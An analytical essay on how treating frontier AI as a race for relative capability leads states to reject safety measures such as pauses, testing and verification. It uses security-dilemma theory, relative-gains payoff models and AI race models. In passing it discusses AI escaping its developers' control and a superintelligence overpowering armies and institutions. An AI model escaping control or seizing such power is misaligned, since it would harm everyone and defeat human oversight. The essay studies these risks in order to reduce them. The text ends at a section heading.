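# How Treating AI as a Contest over Relative Capability Changes Which Safety Measures States Accept

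## Two ways for a state to see AI: shared danger or contest

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are general-purpose models. The same model can write software, read satellite pictures, help design a drug or plan an attack on a computer network. Policy documents call the strongest of these models "frontier" AI. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and governments have had to decide what sort of problem the models pose.

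Under the absolute-risk framing of AI policy, frontier AI is a source of harm whose size does not depend on which state is ahead. A model that escapes its developers' control is dangerous wherever they live. Under the relative-capability framing, AI is a contest, and a state's position compared with its rivals is what counts. A government can hold both views at once. The question is whether a government that mainly sees a contest will reject safety measures that it would accept if it mainly saw a shared danger.

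### The same test, seen from London and from the Pentagon

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, he fears AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, in ways nobody can fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails, including one that lets independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no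 reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

That argument applies regardless of who builds the model, and countries other than Britain share it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of its risks are "inherently international in nature".

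The US strategy for military AI treats it as a contest. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent his commanders the strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race with no end in sight, and concluded that "speed wins". He told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its makers or users intend. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

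Burnham and Hegseth ask different questions about testing a model before anyone relies on it. Burnham sees danger in skipping the test, and asks whether someone independent has examined the model and what they found. Hegseth asks how long the test will take and what an adversary will have fielded in the meantime. He accepts that a badly aligned model is dangerous, but he thinks waiting for the result is more dangerous.

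Comparing Burnham with Hegseth is not quite fair, because Burnham was talking about frontier AI in general, while Hegseth was instructing armed forces, which have to measure themselves against an adversary. But the language of contest in Washington extends well beyond the Pentagon. Hegseth aligned his memo with the national AI Action Plan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

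### The security dilemma

A government can reason as Hegseth does without wanting to dominate anyone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety. The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Some protective steps don't have this effect, just as bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, and a fleet that size could also seize German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

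Jervis described the problem as a game between two players, each of whom can cooperate (hold back) or defect (arm). Each most fears holding back alone. In the Stag Hunt version, both like mutual restraint best, and only that fear keeps them from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would most like to arm while the other holds back, so it has a reason to arm even if it expects restraint from the other. The more a state stands to lose by holding back alone, the less it can risk waiting to see what the other does.

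The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state that feels threatened can restore its safety by spending less than its rival did. The rival's response is smaller still, and the race dies down. If attack has the advantage, both sides invest in it, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first.

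The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fixed guns in a fortress can hold territory but not take it, so a state that relies on them threatens nobody, while one that invests in heavy mobile artillery gives its neighbours warning. Jervis thought this variable was the more powerful one, because an advantage for defence only softens the dilemma, while a visible difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". His modern example was nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's missiles as well as its cities, so each new one was a threat that the other side had reason to respond to. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate for most military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines, so each side could ignore however many the other built.

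Together the variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want to keep what they have must behave like aggressors. | The dilemma operates, but states can find policies that leave both fairly secure. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. |

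Jervis placed Europe before 1914 close to the doubly dangerous corner because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly and easily. Once war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that the decade would have been doubly stable if statesmen had understood the weapons they already owned. Beliefs about a technology can therefore create a security dilemma even when the technology itself would not.

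### Where AI falls

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI for cyber defenders, gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a network to find its weak points. A defender uses the results to repair those weak points, while an attacker uses them to break in. Because both use the same tool, an outside observer can't infer anything about its owner's intentions from the fact that they have it.

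Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. AI depends more on software and data than on specialised hardware, so a military can convert a civilian system quickly, perhaps in hours where older technologies took months. A drone network that monitors crops could, with small adjustments, scout a battlefield. A warship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, which used to help distinguish warships from cargo vessels. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about civilian and military uses, whereas Jervis distinguished offence from defence (an air-defence battery is military and mostly defensive). But an observer who cannot tell whether a data centre serves an army cannot judge whether the army's purposes are defensive. AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike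 planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and estimates of what a given system can do are often wrong.

Governments can partly choose how easy it is to tell military AI from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos at remote sites and left the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could separate military AI in a similar way by running it on its own networks and distinct hardware. That seems plausible for AI inside a missile, but less so for a general-purpose model that an army buys from a commercial supplier. Hegseth's strategy moves away from such separation by giving three million staff access to commercial models.

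Whether AI favours offence or defence is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in unpredictable ways; it mentions one study suggesting that attackers already have the edge in biosecurity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the question may be poorly posed, since "balance" can refer to stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and treats the direction of AI's effect as the better question. On nuclear weapons, James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects that even AI as capable as people at most mental work would not permit a reliable disarming strike, because defenders have decoys and other means of delivery and an attacker could never rehearse. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear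 of such a strike, even if groundless, could make states quick to launch.

AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be told apart, but nobody knows whether offense or defense has the advantage. If 1914 is any guide, what leaders assume about which side has the advantage may matter as much as which side actually has it.

### The measures in dispute

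An alignment tax is the loss of performance, speed or money that comes from making an AI system behave as intended. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. Suppose a supplier needs 50 days to check a model for military work and fix any problems. The extra 20 days are an alignment tax, and the supplier could lose the contract because of them.

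A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, by one state or several. In 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Between states, the more usual proposal is a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards one. A state that thinks in terms of a contest may never consider a moratorium. Jervis found a similar omission in a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian border, where Russia might build one too. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did. He recommended building, although he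 noted that if both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off.

An evaluation commitment is a promise to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, which may or may not include a duty to act on the results. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain launched its institute around the time of the Bletchley summit so that the state could do its own safety testing. Burnham has now offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the offer does not oblige a company that accepts to hold back a model that does badly.

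Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear power plants. Verification matters in a Stag Hunt, where each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Jervis argued that in this situation inspection provides much of the protection each side needs and makes the risk of restraint acceptable.

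### Three claims about what the framing does

People who argue that talk of an AI race makes states reject safety measures may mean any of three things, and what could be done about it depends on which they mean.

Those who say the framing matters may mean that it changes what states want. Jervis distinguished how much a state will give up for more security from how much threat it perceives. After the First World War, France was readier than Britain to give up other goods for security, and it also saw Germany as more of a menace. A government that comes to value being ahead for its own sake, so that a rival's gain counts as its own loss, has moved from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Assuring it that its rival will hold back then doesn't help, because it would treat the rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

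The framing may instead change what a state believes about the other side without changing what it wants. At a US Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". He assumed the Soviet Union knew America's intentions were defensive, so any Soviet objection could only be a sign of bad intentions. Statements can also shape beliefs abroad. Jervis thought that other countries' views on whether nuclear superiority mattered came largely from the American debate, so American officials could have weakened the idea that it did by calling it nonsense. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly advises a country that leads in AI to avoid overselling what the technology will do for its military power. He adds that companies looking for investment have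 every reason to oversell it, and that they are louder than the government. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, American talk of winning could persuade it to start. But mistaken beliefs can at least be corrected, by inspection among other means.

The remaining possibility is that the framing changes neither what a government wants nor what it believes, and only supplies a reason for what it would do anyway. Jervis observed that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make a state welcome arms for their own sake. Hegseth's memo is consistent with this reading. He invokes the race to attack slow contracting and hiring rules, which a defence secretary might want to fix even without a rival. He also gives his officials 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", which will be another primary criterion for buying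 models, because he objects to what he calls ideological "tuning". He is thus adding an evaluation he favours while treating test and evaluation in general as something the department has no time for. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks may add only a few days and the 30-day rule is what a sincere fear of falling behind would produce.

An observer can tell the three claims apart only when circumstances change. If a rival stopped and could prove it, a government that had refused a pause out of mistaken fear should now agree to one. A government that wanted the lead for its own sake would press on, and one that had used the race as a pretext would look for another pretext. Until something like that happens, officials would talk about the race in much the same words in all three cases.

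## How counting relative gains changes the value of a safety measure

A government that treats AI as a contest would still suffer if a model escaped its makers' control, so it is not obvious why it would refuse a measure that makes escape less likely. The most developed answer comes from an older debate among international relations scholars about whether states judge an agreement by what they gain or by how much more they gain than the other side.

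### The debate over relative gains

In the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalist scholars held that states mostly pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever leaves them better off. On that view, the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, and international institutions can help by making it easier to spot. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may also reject an agreement that would benefit it, even if nobody would cheat, because its partner would benefit more and could later turn the difference into military or bargaining power.

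Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the agreement's value to the state, V is what the state gets, W is what its partner gets, and k is how much the state minds the gap. If an agreement gives the state 3 and its partner 5, a state with a k of 0 values it at 3 and signs. A state with a k of 2 values the same agreement at 3 − 2(5 − 3) = −1 and stays out.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might care about relative gains and asked how much difference this would make to cooperation. It makes a large difference between two states but a smaller one among more, because a state that rejects a deal for fear that its partner will gain more may fall behind all the others that keep making deals. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

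In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argued that both camps in international relations had built their conclusions into their assumptions. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), explains this criticism by comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it faces many competitors or none, and they explain its behaviour by the market it is in. The two camps instead made different assumptions about what states want, so no evidence about how states behave could settle their disagreement.

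Powell built a model in which states care only about their own gains but can use an advantage to attack. When the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option, a gap in gains is dangerous and cooperation breaks down, but the same states cooperate when those losses would be too high. The model thus explains concern about relative gains by whether the side that gets ahead can use its advantage to do harm. By this reasoning, a government could sensibly ignore a rival's lead in AI for office software while worrying a great deal about its lead in AI tools for breaking into military networks.

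The blog post goes further and argues that all gains are relative, because anything important enough to fight over has to be divided, so more for one side is less for the other. That is a fair description of territory and of the lead in AI, but not of a lower chance of a runaway model, which neither side gains at the other's expense. A safety measure usually both lowers a danger that the rivals share and affects the lead.

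### A payoff that counts the rival's result

Suppose that a state values any outcome at its own result minus *w* times its rival's result, where *w* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the state cares only about its own result, which is the pure absolute-risk framing, and at 1 it cares only about the gap between the two results. Grieco's formula is equivalent apart from scale, with *w* equal to k/(1 + k), and models of technology races use a similar parameter called enmity. The example that follows is an illustration, since nobody has measured *w* for any government and the other numbers are invented.

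Now take a safety measure, such as testing each new model before release. It makes a shared disaster less likely, and that is worth *b* to each of the two states. It costs the state that adopts it *c*. The adopter's own result changes by *b* − *c*, while its rival gains *b* for nothing. To the adopter, the measure is therefore worth

(*b* − *c*) − *wb* = (1 − *w*)*b* − *c*

and it will adopt the measure alone only if *w* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.5, the limit is 0.25. The table gives the value to one state of each combination of choices.

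| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both adopt** | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| **Only this state adopts** | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Only the rival adopts** | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| **Neither adopts** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *w* = 0, the state does better by adopting the measure whether or not its rival does. At *w* = 0.5, it does better by refusing in either case, even though both states would prefer joint adoption (1.25 each) to none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for every *w* between 0.25 and 1. An enforceable treaty could still let the two states reach joint adoption. At *w* = 1, even a perfect treaty is worth nothing to either state, because averting a shared disaster does not change the gap between them.

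A state can also refuse a safety measure without seeing AI as a contest. If the cost in the example were 3, a state with *w* = 0 would refuse to act alone because the cost would exceed its own benefit of 2, although both states would gain if both adopted the measure. This is ordinary free riding, which also hampers climate policy. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a government is thinking in relative terms. A state that does think in relative terms will also refuse measures whose cost is less than *b* but more than (1 − *w*)*b*.

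Grieco's worry about who gains more returns when the costs are uneven. Suppose joint adoption costs the leading state 3 and its rival 0.5. The leader accepts only if its *w* is below about 0.29. If the two split the same total evenly, both would accept at any *w* below 1. James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states always face this kind of problem before enforcement, because a treaty can be arranged in many ways and they must first agree on one. Relative concerns make that bargaining harder, because a state that takes over one unit of cost from its rival loses that unit and also makes the rival better off, which lowers its payoff by 1 + *w*.

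Snidal's result about numbers probably doesn't apply here. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case; *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models only two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated. Adding more states would not change the value of the measure either. If a state compares itself with the average of ten rivals, each of the ten still receives *b* when that state adopts the measure, so the value is still (1 − *w*)*b* − *c*. Unlike trade, which benefits those who trade, lower shared risk benefits everyone, so a state that helps reduce it gains ground on nobody. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, also states that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which nobody can be kept from enjoying. The summary rests on a master's dissertation, which is weak support, but the calculation above leads to the same conclusion.

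### Which measures should survive

Most safety measures do more than lower a shared risk. Testing may catch a fault that would have made a weapon fail, which helps its owner and nobody else. Call that private benefit *p*. A measure may also tell the rival something useful, as published test results or an inspector's visit can, and *g* is what the rival gains from that information. A state then adopts the measure alone if

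*p* + (1 − *w*)*b* − *c* − *wg* > 0

At *w* = 0, the state doesn't mind what its rival learns, so the information term drops out and the state accepts the measure if *p* + *b* > *c*. At *w* = 1, the shared benefit drops out instead, and the state accepts the measure only if *p* > *c* + *g*. The private benefit then has to outweigh the cost and the information revealed to the rival combined.

The next table applies the test to five measures. The values are again invented, but they roughly match what each measure does.

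| Measure | *p* | *b* | *c* | *g* | A state adopts it alone if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | *w* is below 0.2 |
| Testing models and publishing the full results | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | *w* is below 0.5 |
| Testing models and keeping the results secret | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | *w* is below 0.75 |
| Testing whether a system will fail in battle | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | always |
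| Guarding model weights against theft | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | *w* is above 0.5 |

The pause does far more for shared safety than any other measure in the table, but it is the first that states reject as *w* rises. Publication alone loses the testing programme a good part of its support. States accept the battle test at any *w* because its benefits make up for its drawbacks.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them has the model. Guarding them lowers a shared risk, because criminals could steal them, but it also keeps them from the rival, so *g* is negative. A state that cares nothing for its relative position would not think this measure worthwhile, but a state in a contest would. Other values of *p*, *b*, *c* and *g* would change the limits in the last column and might reorder them, but in every case, as *w* rises, a measure loses value if *b*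 + *g* is positive and gains value if *b* + *g* is negative. Counting relative gains therefore favours measures that leave the rival worse off over those that leave it better off, largely regardless of how much they reduce the danger.

Hegseth's strategy for military AI has some of this pattern, since the objectivity benchmarks it adds have a high *p*. Other US decisions point to a lower *w*. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. To them, this suggests that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Selling chips brings a private gain *p* and gives the rival a gain *g*, so a government sells if *p* is greater than *wg*. A government that cared only about the gap (*w* = 1) would sell only if it thought the chips were worth less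 to China than the sale was to the United States. Officials may have thought that. If they didn't, their *w* is well below 1, at least in decisions about trade.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The formula assumes that a state's precautions are worth *b* whether or not its rival takes any, so the state's best choice never depends on what the rival does. This limits its use for the largest measures, because a race to superintelligence may be different. If one state is rushing without precautions, the other's caution may add very little safety, whereas restraint by both could add a great deal. Each state would then want to do whatever the other does. This is Jervis's Stag Hunt, which recent writers on AI also call a trust dilemma.

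Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the more pessimistic reading in 2024. He argued that a state a few months behind might never catch up, and that any treaty would be too easy to break out of. Each side would therefore be tempted to race even if the other kept its word, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer this argument from the inside. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, they reason, the new system must improve too fast for rivals to keep up, and it must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. But those conditions make the race dangerous to the runner as well:

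- A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres before anyone finished it. Secrecy would be hard to keep on that scale, and if spies got through, the rival could simply copy the work and the lead would vanish.
- A system able to overpower every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Very fast improvement would also leave them the least time to work out how to keep control.
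- Whoever controlled the system could overpower the institutions of their own country, which is an awkward result for people who want to race in order to protect democracy.

On this account, a state gains much less from racing alone than it might seem. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since it gets 10 instead of 2, so it races only when it expects its rival to race.

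With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back as long as the chance that its rival also holds back is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The exact figure means little, since they chose the payoffs to illustrate the structure of the game, but the reasoning holds whenever mutual restraint is much better than any other outcome.

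It depends heavily, though, on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states seek security and don't want superiority for its own sake, which amounts to setting *w* at 0. A state with *w* = 0.5 facing the same payoffs would need to be 33 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. At *w* = 0.8 it would need to be certain. Above 0.8, the state values racing alone more than mutual restraint, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no assurance about the rival helps.

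*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is low and a Stag Hunt when it is high. It assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and that neither side gains or loses if nobody builds. Under these assumptions, if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes when the chance of losing control reaches 10 percent. Including *w* raises that threshold, because the state now also values its rival's defeat and gives less weight to a disaster that strikes both.

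| *w* | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back (payoffs from Katzke and Futerman) | Chance of losing control above which mutual restraint is stable (payoffs from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% |

According to the forum post, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have put the danger at 10 percent or more. Two governments could both accept an estimate of 15 percent and still act differently. One with a *w* of 0 would keep to a mutual halt if it trusted its rival to do the same, while one with a *w* of 0.5 would break it. Because they already agree about the danger, it would take much stronger evidence of danger to persuade the second government to keep to the halt.

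A model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, shows where the dividing line comes from. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for people at most mental work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *r* because of the added risk.

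Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but adds a risk of *r*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is larger, it is what RAND's researchers call a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable and both countries prefer caution. With relative concern *w* included, the gain counts 1 + *w* times, since whatever the accelerating country wins its rival loses. The added risk counts only 1 − *w* times, since the rival suffers it too. With a gain of 2 and an added risk of 3, mutual caution is stable when *w* is 0 but not once *w* exceeds 0.2. Because relative concern increases the weight of the gain and reduces that of the risk, a fairly modest amount can matter when the two are close. When they are far apart, as in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, it takes a great deal to change the outcome. That fits Snidal's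 finding that relative gains do less damage when the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma.

Even in a real prisoner's dilemma, players may cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can later punish the other for cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* warns against relying on this in international politics, where one side may be able to eliminate the other and so end the game. AGI raises the same difficulty. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive in an unknown round and end the game. Suppose each country chooses one pace permanently, and accelerating alone is worth 1 more than caution in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, caution has to be worth at least 0.11 more than accelerating in each of the other rounds to hold. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to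 be worth at least 1 more. So cooperation gets harder as AGI appears to get closer. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a race model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

### Fear of losing and the wish to be ahead

A government that accepts terrible risks to stay in the race does not necessarily have a high *w*. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Such officials might still care about more than the gap between the two states.

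Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why. The United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to a decisive Chinese advantage, which the United States considers equally bad. So it builds, choosing a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome over a 20 percent chance. It does this even though its *w* is 0, meaning that it fears only for itself and takes no satisfaction in China's losses.

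An agreement could change this government's mind. If inspection cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent, then by the same reasoning the United States should stop, unless *w* were high enough that it would carry on anyway. Both readings predict a race when trust is missing, so a race is not evidence for the prisoner's dilemma reading over the other, though it is often presented that way.

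Powell's argument suggests that *w* can change too, since states worry about a gap when the other side can use it to hurt them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers a way to quantify this. In its model, a safe win is worth 1 and the loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so an advantage of 1 leaves the loser with nothing. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states that are fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's equations imply that if the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable only when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of what the winner gets, that threshold falls to 0.8 times. Making defeat easier to live with therefore halves the fear of catastrophe needed to keep both states from racing, even if they are just as selfish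 and no more afraid of the technology.

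## Alignment tax: how much safety a state buys when it can lose its lead

A state that has turned down a pause still has to decide how much safety work to do. That work takes researchers, computing power and time that the state could otherwise use to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this choice, and later researchers have extended the model.

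### A race in which caution costs speed

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so full safety cancels out one unit of capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30 percent risk of disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish their AIs.

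Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity rises with how much a state loses by coming second and how much it minds its rival's gain, which is *w* in the relative-gains formula. If coming second to a safe winner is worth 0.7 before counting the rival's gain, *e* is 0.3 for a state with a *w* of 0 and about 0.7 for a state with a *w* of 0.5.

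Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, so it expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
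- It can undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just under *s* − *D*. It then wins, and expects just under *s* − *D*.

Undercutting pays if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than *D*/*e*. The most safety that the leader can afford without provoking the second team is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3, this gives:

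| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The leader can't simply be more careful. Suppose that, in the middle row, it tries a safety level of 0.7. The second team would get 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 by accepting defeat, but almost 0.4 by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. So it undercuts the leader, and unless the leader cuts back in reply, the leader's extra caution raises the chance that the first powerful AI causes a disaster from 50 percent to 60 percent.

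Both teams in this example judge the danger correctly, and the lead and the technology are the same in every row. So if the relative-capability framing raises a government's enmity, it can turn a safe race into a very dangerous one without changing what anybody believes about AI. The exact percentages mean little, because the model assumes that full safety removes all risk, which no real developer can promise.

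### What rivals know about each other

A leader can use the *D*/*e* rule only if it knows how far behind its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know less. They let chance assign each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability tend to be large too, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

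| What each team knows | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when neither team knows either team's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner can emerge whenever the two teams are close. If capabilities range widely, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. With lower enmity and a narrower range, private knowledge is more dangerous.

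This "curse of too much information", as Armstrong and colleagues call it, would be an argument against letting rivals see test results, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a chance of winning that rises with the gap in scores. How steeply it rises depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 86 percent of the time when it is 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the *D*/*e* rule applies again.

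In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states do less of it. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and states that learn they are level have less reason to abandon their precautions. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. The curse therefore applies to races in which a tiny lead decides the winner. Most competition over AI today is not like that, though some people expect the last stretch before superintelligence to be.

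In the late 1950s, secrecy about the size of the Soviet missile force led the United States to build up its own quickly. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched publicly in 1957. The two countries were nearly level at the time, and the United States sped up its own programme in response.

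Both cases show a state speeding up, which isn't quite the same as dropping its precautions. The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing their results. Within a few years the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists had a lingering fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, states will care least about safety when they can see how to build the most dangerous systems.

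Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. That seems right for AI, since a state in second place will still be running powerful models. Dropping the assumption makes the modelled race more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each adopts only 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

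### The rival just behind

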